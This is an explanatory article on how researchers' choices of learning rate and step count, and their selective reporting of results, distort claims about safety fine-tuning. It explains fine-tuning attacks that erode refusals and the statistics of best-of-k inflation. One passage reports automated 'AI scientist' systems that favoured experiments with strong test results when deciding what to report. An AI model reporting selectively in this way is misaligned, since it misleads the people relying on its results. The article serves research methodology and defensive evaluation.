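# Selective reporting of hyperparameter settings in safety fine-tuning research

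## Learning rate, step count and the headline result

Selective reporting of hyperparameter settings happens when researchers train a model under several settings, choose which results to publish based on how they came out, and do not say so. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person fixes before training starts, unlike the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Safety fine-tuning research studies how further training strengthens or weakens a language model's refusal of dangerous requests. The learning rate and the number of training steps are two hyperparameters that have a large effect on the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that researchers usually run such an experiment once, with fixed settings, because computing time is expensive. A paper's headline result may therefore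 come from a single learning rate and a single step count.

### What a training run consists of

Fine-tuning takes a model that a developer has already trained and trains it further on a smaller dataset, such as customer-service dialogues, maths problems or, for an attacker, answers to harmful requests. At each step, the training program takes a few examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight so that the model fits those examples better. The program then moves each weight slightly in that direction, and the learning rate controls how far. Typical learning rates run from 0.00001 (written 1e-5) to 0.0001 (1e-4).

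The batch size is the number of examples in one step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The step count is therefore the number of examples in the dataset divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked their models with 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at a batch size of 8 for three epochs, which comes to 3,375 steps. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran one attack with ten examples at a batch size of 10 for five epochs, which comes to five steps. The first attack took 675 times as many steps in fewer epochs, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to the length of a run.

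The schedule is the plan for changing the learning rate during the run. Zloczower and colleagues raise it from zero over the first 337 steps (the warmup) and then lower it along a cosine curve, and the learning rate they quote is the peak. A copy of the model saved at step 300 of that run (a checkpoint) differs from a finished run of 300 steps, because at step 300 the learning rate has not yet reached its peak. Zloczower and colleagues warn that for this reason their early checkpoints do not show the least training an attacker would need. According to Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, schedules that lower the learning rate interact particularly strongly with the length of training, so a schedule that suits one step count may not suit another.

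Together these settings make up a configuration. Two runs with the same configuration can still differ, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times, changing only the seed. The most extreme case was a small Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions. It fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers rather than from the training.

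For *TamperBench*, a test suite for attacks on open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep, a set of runs with different configurations, for every pairing of a model with an attack. They used a search program to test 40 configurations per pairing and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

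### How far the weights travel

Learning rate and step count belong together because of how the usual training algorithm works. That algorithm is Adam, or its close variant AdamW, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out a small constant and a correction for the first steps, it then changes the weight by

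change = −(learning rate) × m / √v

The gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator of m/√v, so multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the weight change the same. The ratio is usually no larger than about 1 (the exception is a gradient that is nearly always zero), so a single step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. After t steps, the weight can have moved at most about t times the learning rate from its starting value.

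How close a weight's movement comes to that ceiling depends on how consistently the steps push it in the same direction. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out two cases. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight the same way, the distance it moves grows as the learning rate times t, the number of steps. If the pushes flip sign at random because each batch differs from the last, most of them cancel and the distance grows as the learning rate times √t. At a learning rate of 1e-5 and 1,000 steps, the distance is 0.01 in the first case and about 0.0003 in the second.

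They tested this on small models that had learned an artificial grammar. They then trained the models further on only half of the grammar's rules, at learning rates of 3e-5, 1e-4 and 3e-4. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules in their output, and the curves for the three learning rates coincided when plotted against learning rate times steps. The models' internal representations of those rules lasted far longer. They decayed in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, as would be expected from accumulated noise. Refusal is an output behavior, so the faster process is probably more relevant to the harmful-answer rate, though results from a toy grammar may not carry over to a chatbot's refusals.

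The product of learning rate and step count is only an approximation, because a high learning rate can do extra damage that the product does not capture. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed level of error. At low learning rates, halving the learning rate exactly doubled the number of steps needed. At high learning rates, the models reached the same level of Spanish but lost more of their English.

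Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the further a fine-tuned model's weights were from the original, the more harmful requests it tended to answer. They also added random noise to the original model's weights, without using any training data. Refusals collapsed at a noise level where general usefulness had only begun to decline. This suggests that refusal is among the first behaviours a model loses as its weights move.

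Direction also matters. A model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly answered 16% of harmful requests, while one fine-tuned on a sample of similar size from ORCA, another instruction dataset, answered none. The training method matters too. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so their learning rate of 1e-4 is not comparable with the same rate in a study that trains every weight. Batch size matters mostly because it changes the step count, since a smaller batch means more steps over the same number of epochs. Google advises in its tuning guidance that final performance should not depend on batch size if the other optimizer settings are well tuned and the run is long enough. A study that changes only the batch size has not met those conditions.

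### The harmful-answer rate

The usual yardstick is the harmful-answer rate: the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. With K requests it is

harmful-answer rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / K

where S is 1 if the answer to that request is harmful and 0 if not. Kim and colleagues, like much of the literature, call this the attack success rate.

Nearly all the difficulty in the formula is in S, which the papers measure in different ways. One of the two scoring methods that Kim and colleagues used counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase on a list. The list includes "I'm sorry", but also "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a complete guide to burglary would count as safe if it mentioned that burglary is illegal. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 330 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted only the fives. Fraser and colleagues used 440 requests and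 a judge model that decided whether each answer gave substantial help. Zloczower and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues, report an average of graded scores between 0 and 1 rather than a share of requests.

So a 20% rate may not mean the same thing in two different papers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for attacks that use prompts rather than fine-tuning, and find that the meaning of the rate shifts even within single studies. A low rate also doesn't always mean that the model refused. Qi and colleagues saw that extra epochs did not necessarily raise the rate, and suspected that the overtrained model had become worse at answering. Careful studies therefore measure general ability as well as harmfulness.

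### Three kinds of claim

Papers use these measurements to argue for three rather different things.

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody intends it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, at the officially recommended learning rate of 2e-5 and batch size of 128. The model's harmful-answer rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on school maths, sentiment labels and code. A single clean run is enough to establish that this can happen, but not how large the effect normally is.

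A durability claim is a claim that a safeguard built into a model will keep it refusing harmful requests after further fine-tuning. Durability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't control what they do with them. Zloczower and colleagues survey fifteen recent defenses of this kind. The claim covers every fine-tuning run within a stated range, so a single run in that range that brings back harmful answers refutes it. The attacker also chooses the configuration, so the most damaging one matters more than the average one.

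The remaining kind of claim is that one protective method beats another, or beats doing nothing. *Unforgotten Safety* compares standard fine-tuning with several methods for preserving old skills during training, and Kim and colleagues compare a method that averages the weights over time with several rivals. Each result in such a comparison depends on its configuration, so an unlucky configuration for the rival helps the claim just as much as a lucky one for the favourite. Hossain and colleagues try to prevent this by giving every model the same 40-trial hyperparameter search.

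### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a team has built a safeguard into a language model. The team fine-tunes this model and an otherwise identical undefended one on the same harmful data, at three learning rates and three step counts. Each figure comes from a separate run, 18 in all, with the same batch size, schedule type and seed. The real study by Zloczower and colleagues has a very similar design, with three learning rates and 21 checkpoints along each run.

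Harmful-answer rate, undefended / defended (invented data):

| Learning rate | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 10% / 6% | 22% / 9% | 45% / 20% |
| 3e-5 | 25% / 8% | 55% / 15% | 75% / 52% |
| 1e-4 | 60% / 38% | 80% / 74% | 82% / 81% |

The results roughly track the product of learning rate and step count, which approximates how far training moves the weights. A learning rate of 1e-5 for 300 steps and one of 3e-5 for 100 steps have the same product and give similar results (22/9 and 25/8). A learning rate of 1e-4 for 100 steps does more damage than 1e-5 for 1,000 steps (60/38 against 45/20), although those products are also equal. The safeguard makes a large difference only at intermediate settings. It makes little difference at the lowest learning rate and step count because there is little harm to prevent, and almost none at the highest because the training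 overwhelms it.

The team could report in its abstract that the safeguard cuts harmful answers from 55% to 15%. That is true at a learning rate of 3e-5 and 300 steps, the setting with the largest gap in the grid.

The team could instead accurately report a median fall of 17 percentage points, since the nine gaps are 1, 4, 6, 13, 17, 22, 23, 25 and 40. But the median depends on which cells the team included. Adding a row at 3e-4, where both models would presumably be near 82%, would add three gaps of about zero and lower the median to about 10 points, even though the safeguard would be the same.

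The team could instead report that the safeguard gives almost no protection in the worst case, since the highest rate anywhere in the grid is 82% for the undefended model and 81% for the defended model.

The numbers in all of these headlines are correct, but a reader would probably conclude from the first that the safeguard works and from the last that it does not. Methodologists call the choice of headline a researcher degree of freedom because the team could defensibly have chosen differently and the choice can change the result.

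Most readers see only one cell of the grid, the headline configuration, usually with the learning rate and step count in an appendix. Suppose it is the cell with 55% and 15%. The team may have run nothing else, copied the settings from an earlier paper, or looked at all nine cells and reported the best. The printed numbers would be identical in each case, so a reader can't tell from them how the team chose the settings.

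## When choosing a configuration becomes a researcher degree of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem before machine learning researchers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as when to stop recruiting people and whose answers to exclude. These decisions usually have several reasonable options. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers used different cut-offs to exclude reaction times as "too fast". Some excluded the fastest 2.5%, while others excluded times below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the nicest result.

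They demonstrated the danger with a real experiment. Students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates. The Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04, even though a song can't change anyone's birth date. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.) The researchers first reported 20 students and two songs. They then disclosed that they had used 34 students, three songs and a dozen questions, and had checked the result after about every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

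Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, where any "effect" is a false positive. A single planned test produces one 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%, and adding ten observations per group when the first test found no effect raised it to 7.7%. The option to adjust for gender alone raised it to 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three conditions alone raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would find a false positive 60.7% of the time. They attribute such choices to ambiguity and wishful thinking rather than malice.

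### Forking paths, p-hacking, HARKing and fabrication

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, extended the criticism to researchers who run only one analysis. Write y for the data, φ for all the choices that go into an analysis, and T for the resulting test. Three procedures then look alike in print:

- T(y; φ): the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one analysis, but the data shaped the choices, and other data would have led to other choices.
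- T(y; φ_best): the researcher runs many analyses and reports the best.

With forking paths, researchers run one analysis, but their choice of analysis depends on the data, T(y; φ(y)). With p-hacking, or "fishing", they try several analyses and report the best, T(y; φ_best). One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days and found that women wear red or pink more often at peak fertility. A study of fertility and voting, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If the clothing data had looked better with the second set of days, that team could have used it in good conscience and cited precedent. Gelman and Loken think most researchers are in this position. They can truthfully deny fishing, but that doesn't show they would have run the same analysis on different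 data.

These distinctions apply fairly directly to fine-tuning. A team that writes down a learning rate of 2e-5 and three epochs, runs that configuration and publishes the result whatever it is has fixed φ. If the team runs the same configuration and stops because the safeguard held, but would have tried 1e-5 if it had failed, it is on a forking path. If it runs twelve configurations and publishes the best as though it were the only one, it is doing what psychologists call p-hacking, although many safety papers report no p-value and the selection acts on the harmful-answer rate itself.

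The term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", comes from the psychologist Norbert Kerr's article *HARKing* (1998). It means presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, see a machine learning version in the habit of testing many ideas on a benchmark and publishing the most promising. In safety work, a team might set out to show that its safeguard survives any fine-tuning, discover that it survives only low learning rates, and then write an introduction about the importance of protecting models against light customization. Every configuration and number in that paper could be accurate, but the introduction would falsely imply that the team had set out to study light customization.

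Rubin, who objects to condemning all HARKing, holds that researchers may drop a tested hypothesis only if the test was poor and the hypothesis has no bearing on their conclusions. That is a good rule for training runs too. A team can leave out a run that crashed, but not one that worked properly and produced the opposite result.

P-hacking, HARKing and forking paths involve numbers from real runs, whereas fabrication means reporting numbers that no run produced. Someone who suspects a team of selecting its configuration is therefore not accusing it of fraud.

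### The argument for learning rate and step count

The case against a single reported configuration has three premises:

1. Before the team saw any results, several configurations were defensible.
2. The result differs among those configurations.
3. The team was more likely to report a configuration if its result looked good.

It follows that the reported number is, on average, better than a defensible configuration picked without seeing the results would give. The excess has two parts. Let x be the number in the paper and c* the headline configuration. Let r(c) be the result that configuration c gives on average over many seeds, and R the average of r(c) over all the defensible configurations. Then

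x − R = [x − r(c*)] + [r(c*) − R]

The first bracket is luck, and it disappears when somebody repeats the run. The second is a real advantage that holds at c* but not in general. In the invented grid of the previous section, the best cell had a gap of 40 percentage points. If reruns of that cell average 34 and the other eight gaps are exact, R is about 16. Of the 24 points of excess, 6 are then luck and 18 come from the choice of configuration.

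All three premises can fail, and each fails in a different way.

Choosing a configuration becomes a researcher degree of freedom when several configurations are defensible. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many choices in AI experiments that are easy to change, affect results, and have no principled default. Learning rate and step count are easy to change and affect results, but they sometimes have a principled default. A team that uses the developer's recommended learning rate, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2, has a reason for its choice that doesn't depend on its results.

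Other values are plainly broken. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, swept the learning rate of two rival methods from 5e-7 to 5e-5. Every rate from 2e-6 upwards did worse than the 1e-6 used in the main experiments, and accuracy eventually collapsed to nearly zero. Researchers don't have to include collapsed runs in an average, but they have to identify them by something other than the safety result, such as the training error or a test of general ability. Otherwise they can call any unwelcome run broken.

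Whether a setting works also depends on the method. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, found that LoRA worked with a learning rate of 1e-2, while ordinary fine-tuning needed 1e-3. Comparing the two methods at a single learning rate would look fair but could severely impair one of them.

The size of an effect nearly always varies with the configuration, but the ranking of methods or datasets is often steadier. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorted the Dolly instructions into five subsets by how much each was expected to damage a model's safety, then fine-tuned a Qwen model on each subset. At a learning rate of 1e-5, even the riskiest subset produced a harmful-answer rate of only 13.9%, far lower than at higher learning rates, but the order of the five subsets was the same at every learning rate. *SPQR* (2025),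 a benchmark of safety methods, also found that the ranking of methods held as the learning rate rose from 1e-6 to 1e-4, although robustness fell smoothly.

Sometimes the overall conclusion doesn't depend on which configuration is chosen. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer by training them on another model's responses. The training made them less safe, and no learning rate in the tested range produced a net improvement. Choosing among those rates could have changed the size of the reported harm but not the overall conclusion.

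*AsFT* (2025), which proposes its own defense, found that two rival defenses kept harmful answers low only within a narrow band of learning rates. An experimenter's choice of learning rate can therefore determine whether those defenses appear to work. This finding favors the paper's own method, so it deserves some caution. Fraser and colleagues point out that earlier papers also disagree on whether training for more steps increases or reduces harm. Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues saw harm generally increase with more epochs.

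The spacing of a sweep can reverse a ranking. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares two optimizers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, on a small language model. Nesterov won when the learning rates were 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball won when they were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and either list would look sensible in an appendix. All four values in the second list are also in the first, so the coarse sweep probably skipped the settings that suited Nesterov.

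The premise that results influenced the choice of configuration is the hardest to check from outside, and it may be false for many papers. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at one fixed learning rate. Most of the work in this area took its settings from earlier studies or tuned them only within a narrow range. A team that copies a value and runs it once hasn't used its own results to choose that value.

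By contrast, *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* reports that, in a survey of authors at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers tuned their hyperparameters. Varoquaux, in *survey of machine learning experimental methods at neurips2019 and iclr2020*, adds that almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and that a search typically took fewer than 50 runs. Tuning by hand, which tends to leave no record, is a clear case of φ(y) because the researcher looks at a result before deciding what to try next.

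Neither count covers safety fine-tuning. Researchers in that field usually run an experiment once, so large undisclosed searches are probably less common there than forking paths, but nobody has measured either.

Selective reporting can happen without a person who is motivated to do it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write the papers themselves. Both use an internal score to decide which experiments to report. Test results are available during scoring, and the score favored experiments with strong test results even when their training or validation results were weak.

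### When tuning is part of the method

Tuning means choosing a configuration based on its results, so doing this is not in itself a fault. A company that adopts a protective training method will tune it before use, so the tuned result is the relevant one. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* shows only the best configuration for each method, on the grounds that a method could lose under one shared setting merely because the setting didn't suit it.

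The defense works only if competing methods get similar tuning. Weakening a baseline, for instance by tuning it less, is known in machine learning as "nerfing" and can happen unintentionally. Similar tuning is hard to define, since a method with four settings needs a longer search than a method with one. But unequal tuning can account for the whole reported improvement. Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants meant to improve on it over a wide range of learning rates, and all ten performed within 1–2% of each other. On the smallest model, the spread was 0.84%. The best learning rate for one variant, PiSSA, differed from plain LoRA's by a factor of ten, so comparing them at any single learning rate would have favored one of them.

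*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) measures how much of a proposed improvement to the Muon optimizer remains after tuning. It measures the gap between the new method and the old one at default settings, then again after tuning both, and calls the second gap divided by the first the "survival" of the result. Most of the gain disappeared, but a small real advantage remained and grew with model size. *Frontier Learning* made the same check and found that its new method kept a clear lead. No learning rate in its sweep raised either rival above about 35% accuracy, well short of the new method. The sweep used a single seed, but the margin was large.

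Tuning is no excuse in a durability claim, since a defender who tunes the attacker's learning rate is choosing the opponent's moves.

### Where the comparison with psychology breaks down

In psychology, forking paths are different analyses of one dataset. One of them may happen to fit the noise in that dataset, in which case the finding disappears in new data. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a strong link between political attitudes and performance on a visual judgment task, then repeated the study on a large new sample before publishing. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of success if the first estimate was right, but it produced p = 0.59.

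In fine-tuning, each configuration is a new experiment. The model trained at a learning rate of 3e-5 for 300 steps does refuse more often than an otherwise identical model without the safeguard, and anyone who repeats the run will probably get a similar number. Readers often go wrong by taking a true result about one configuration as a result about the safeguard in general, whereas the Beatles result was itself false.

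This makes the problem less scandalous but also harder to catch, because the usual precautions against noise don't address it. *MetaTT* (2025), which introduces a more compact relative of LoRA, searched a grid of configurations and then reran the best ones on three fixed seeds. Rerunning is good practice and removes most of the luck in training. It shrinks the first bracket in the equation above but leaves the second unchanged. Some of the first may also remain, because a configuration can be lucky in the particular test questions, which stay the same in a rerun.

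Larger test sets don't fully remove the advantage of reporting only the best configuration. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes picking the best seed as pure exploitation of noise, since every seed estimates the same underlying performance, and finds that the benefit fades as the dataset grows. The benefit of picking the best learning rate levels off instead, because some learning rates do perform better than others.

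Significance tests don't help much either. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known image-recognition experiment in which Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. When they also tuned the small constant in Adam's formula, which the original experiment had left at its default, the difference disappeared. Both conclusions looked statistically sound, judging by their confidence intervals. Cooper and colleagues call this "hyperparameter deception" and doubt that statistics can model it, because researchers don't draw their search ranges at random from any known distribution.

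Bell and Kampman argue that reporting how one selected a configuration may make the result more credible, but doesn't show whether the conclusion holds in general. To test that, they want researchers to report results for all reasonable hyperparameter choices, which psychologists call a multiverse analysis. This is expensive for a large model, and researchers still have to decide which choices are reasonable.

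The 61% figure also should not be applied to a sweep of learning rates, because it is the false-positive rate for four particular freedoms in small psychology experiments with no real effect. Gelman and Loken say that multiple paths would matter much less where real differences are large and measurements are precise. Some effects in safety fine-tuning are that large. For example, a model that answers almost no harmful requests before an attack and most of them afterwards has lost its safeguards, whichever of several configurations the attacker used.

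### Five hard cases

A team that tries twelve configurations, reports the best and discloses the search is not reporting selectively, because readers know what it did. The best result still overestimates what a typical configuration would give, but readers know to discount it, and how well they can do so depends on what the team discloses. "We tuned the learning rate" is nearly useless. The team should at least report the range it searched, the number of runs and the selection rule, and preferably the other eleven results too. Lee and colleagues complain that many of the LoRA papers that did tune reported only the final optimum, so readers can't tell whether the search reached the best settings for each method. The claim should also match the procedure, so the team should write "the best of twelve configurations cut harmful answers by 40 points" rather than "our method cuts harmful answers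 by 40 points".

If the same team doesn't report the other eleven runs, it is reporting selectively in the full sense. The training runs and arithmetic haven't changed, but readers now mistake the best of twelve results for an ordinary one. The error is just as large if the team meant well. A successful replication may make matters worse, because it confirms the number at that configuration and makes a general claim that nobody has tested seem more credible. Simmons and colleagues argue that explicit disclosure rules would help because researchers who now omit something would have to write a false statement instead, and few would risk that.

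Copying a published setting is a more awkward case. Suppose an earlier paper picked its learning rate for some safeguard as the best of twelve, and a second team tests that safeguard once, at the published value. The second team has selected nothing, and its fresh seed removes the first paper's luck in training, but the advantage specific to that learning rate carries over in full. Readers see two papers that seem to agree independently, although both depend on one choice of configuration. The bias can also work against the second team. If it is promoting a rival safeguard and beats the old one at the learning rate picked for the old one, the win is more impressive than it looks. The team that copies is not at fault, but its result is as narrow as the original. It should say where the value came from and, if possible, test one or two others. Given how often Lee and colleagues found inherited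 settings, this may well be the most common of the five cases.

A harder case is a team that ran one configuration, liked the result and stopped, but would have tried another if the result had been bad. Suppose a worthless safeguard passes the test by luck 10% of the time. A team that allows itself one retry will publish a success for 19% of worthless safeguards (1 − 0.9²), and about half of those papers will truthfully report a single run. It seems unfair to discount a result because of a run that never happened, and Gelman and Loken admit that the reasoning is somewhat paradoxical. A Bayesian could reply that a success on the first attempt is equally strong evidence whatever the team would have done after a failure. That reply seems right for a reader who knows that it was the first attempt, but most readers don't know this.

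This temptation is hard for researchers to notice in themselves. When a result is bad, the team suspects a bug or a poorly chosen learning rate and investigates, but when a result is good, the team takes it as proof that the settings were right. The reported number can stand as the result of one run, but it isn't evidence that the team would have reported a failure. A team that insists it would have done so can prove it next time by registering its plan in advance, the remedy that *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018) stresses above all.

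Finally, a team may report its whole grid in the appendix but only the best cell in the abstract. The team has hidden nothing, so the term "selective reporting" doesn't fit, but it has still cherry-picked its headline result, and many people will read only the abstract. Simmons and colleagues made a similar point when they argued that publicly posting raw data isn't a sufficient cure, because readers shouldn't have to dig through extra files to learn that a result depends on one decision. An appendix table is much easier to check than a dataset, which makes this the mildest of the faulty cases, and one sentence would fix it. For the invented grid, the abstract could say that the safeguard cut harmful answers by 40 points at its best setting and by a median of 17 over all nine.

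## How much picking the best run inflates a result

When a team picks the best of k runs, that run's score reflects both the real advantage of its configuration and luck in the seed or the test questions. Best-of-k inflation is the part of the score that comes from luck. A short calculation gives its expected size.

This luck nearly always makes the reported result look better than it should. Each run's result may be right on average, but the team reports the best one, and a run is more likely to come out best when its error is favorable. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves more generally that if several estimates are each right on average, the largest of them is on average at least as high as the highest true value.

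### The best of k equally good runs

Suppose that k configurations all have the same true harmful-answer rate. Each run's result is that true rate plus s × Z, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. One draw falls at or below a value z with probability Φ(z), so all k draws do so with probability Φ(z)^k. The average of the largest draw is then

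e_k = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ is the normal bell curve. The best run beats the true value by e_k × s on average. Normal noise is symmetric, so the same holds for the lowest of k results, which is the one a team wants when it measures harmful answers.

If a method has no effect, a test at significance level a produces a false win with probability a. The chance that k independent tests produce no false wins is (1 − a)^k, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)^k.

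Here are both figures for a true rate of 15%, with s at 5 points and a at 0.05:

| Runs (k) | Expected lead of the best run | Expected best result | Chance of a false win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 12.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 9.2% | 23% |
| 9 | 1.49s | 7.6% | 37% |
| 30 | 2.04s | 4.8% | 79% |

A team that tries nine equally good configurations should expect its best result to be about half the true rate.

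The inflation is proportional to s but grows slowly with k. Going from nine runs to thirty adds only about half a standard deviation. Some papers use the shortcut √(2 ln k) in place of e_k, but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it holds only for large k. At k = 4 the shortcut gives 1.67, while the exact figure is 1.03.

An s of 5 points is probably high for a careful safety test. With K test requests and a true rate p, the choice of requests contributes a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K). At a rate of 15%, this is 2.0 points for the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used and 3.6 points for 100 requests. The seed adds more variation. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues saw, five seeds spanned nine points, which fits a standard deviation of about 4. If s were 2 points, the best of nine would be about 12%. Luck can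 therefore plausibly lower a measured rate from 15% to 12% or even 8%, but not from 55% to 15%.

The normal curve is a reasonable assumption in the middle of the scale. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) found approximately normal seed noise in a region around the best settings that covered up to 57% of the search space. The assumption fails near zero, since a measured rate can't fall seven points below a true rate of 1%.

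### When the configurations really differ

In a real sweep some configurations are better than others, and the winner's lead is partly deserved. Hu and Tang worked out the split for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever rewrite scores best on a small set of questions. Let d be the standard deviation of the true values across configurations. If true values and noise are both normal, and the noise is independent, then

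expected lead of the best over the average = e_k × √(d² + s²)

share of that lead due to luck = s² / (d² + s²)

With nine configurations and s = 5 points again, the winner leads by 7.4 points if d is zero, and all of that lead is luck. If d is also 5, the lead is 10.5 points and half of it is luck. If d is 10, the lead is 16.6 points, of which only 3.3 are luck. Larger real differences therefore make the headline result more extreme but also more repeatable.

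They checked this against runs in which they also scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite remained on those 600 questions, depending on the setting, and the model's predictions were close to the observed shares. In a later preregistered study, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Safety test sets are usually closer to the larger size. But these systems reused their questions over many rounds of selection, so the figures don't describe a single sweep.

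A team that reruns its winning configuration to remove the inflation from picking the best run has to leave the original run out of the new average. Averaging the original run with four new ones would keep a fifth of that inflation.

Reruns don't show how far the result extends to other configurations, though for ordinary performance it often extends quite far. According to *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, performance near the best settings falls off roughly with the square of the distance from them, so small changes reduce it only slightly. A safety gap may not be as stable. In the invented grid, it is wide at some settings and nearly gone at others. The team has to run neighboring settings to find out how quickly the gap closes.

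### Correlated configurations and the minP adjustment

The table above assumes independent runs, but runs in one sweep usually share a starting model, a dataset and a set of test questions. If the test questions happen to be easy for a model to refuse, every configuration looks safer. That shared error shifts all the results together and gives no configuration an advantage over the others, so picking the best can exploit only the errors that differ between runs. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the expected lead of the best falls from e_k × s to

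e_k × s × √(1 − ρ)

With nine runs and s = 5, the lead drops from 7.4 points to 5.3 if the runs' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.3 if the correlation is 0.8. Checkpoints saved along a single training run are probably even more strongly correlated.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this inflation in their own software, Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good model for tabular data. They had been reporting the best test score of any candidate model. The √(2 ln k) shortcut, combined with the standard error of a single score, predicted an inflation of 1.30 accuracy points, but the measured average was 0.27. They attribute the difference mainly to scoring the candidates on the same test rows, though the baselines also differ. The prediction compares the best score with the average candidate's, while the measurement compares it with an already well-chosen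 candidate's. The inflation was exactly zero on two thirds of the datasets and 3.25 points on one.

Positive correlation also makes a false win less likely. For nine tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false win is between 5% if all nine always agree and 37% if they are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Because it allows for the worst case, it is too strict for strongly correlated tests and misses real effects.

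Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, recommend a correction that learns the correlation from the data. It works like this:

1. Run all the analyses and note the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle the data so that any real effect disappears, for example by randomly reassigning the outcomes to the patients.
3. Run all the analyses on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value again.
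4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the original one.

The more independently the analyses vary, the more often shuffling produces an unusually small minimum p-value, and the more severe the correction. If the analyses nearly always agree, the correction is mild. One example is a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. The researchers had tested many foods, and in shuffled data a minimum that small turned up about 28% of the time.

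Mandl and colleagues tested the minP adjustment on hospital records, in a study of whether oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications. They identified 48 defensible analyses and ran them all on data with randomly generated outcomes. At least one analysis showed a false effect in 70% of datasets with 100 patients and in 76% of datasets with 3,000. With 48 independent tests, the rate would have been 91%, so the 48 analyses produced false effects about as often as 23 to 28 independent tests would. The minP adjustment reduced the rate to the intended 5%.

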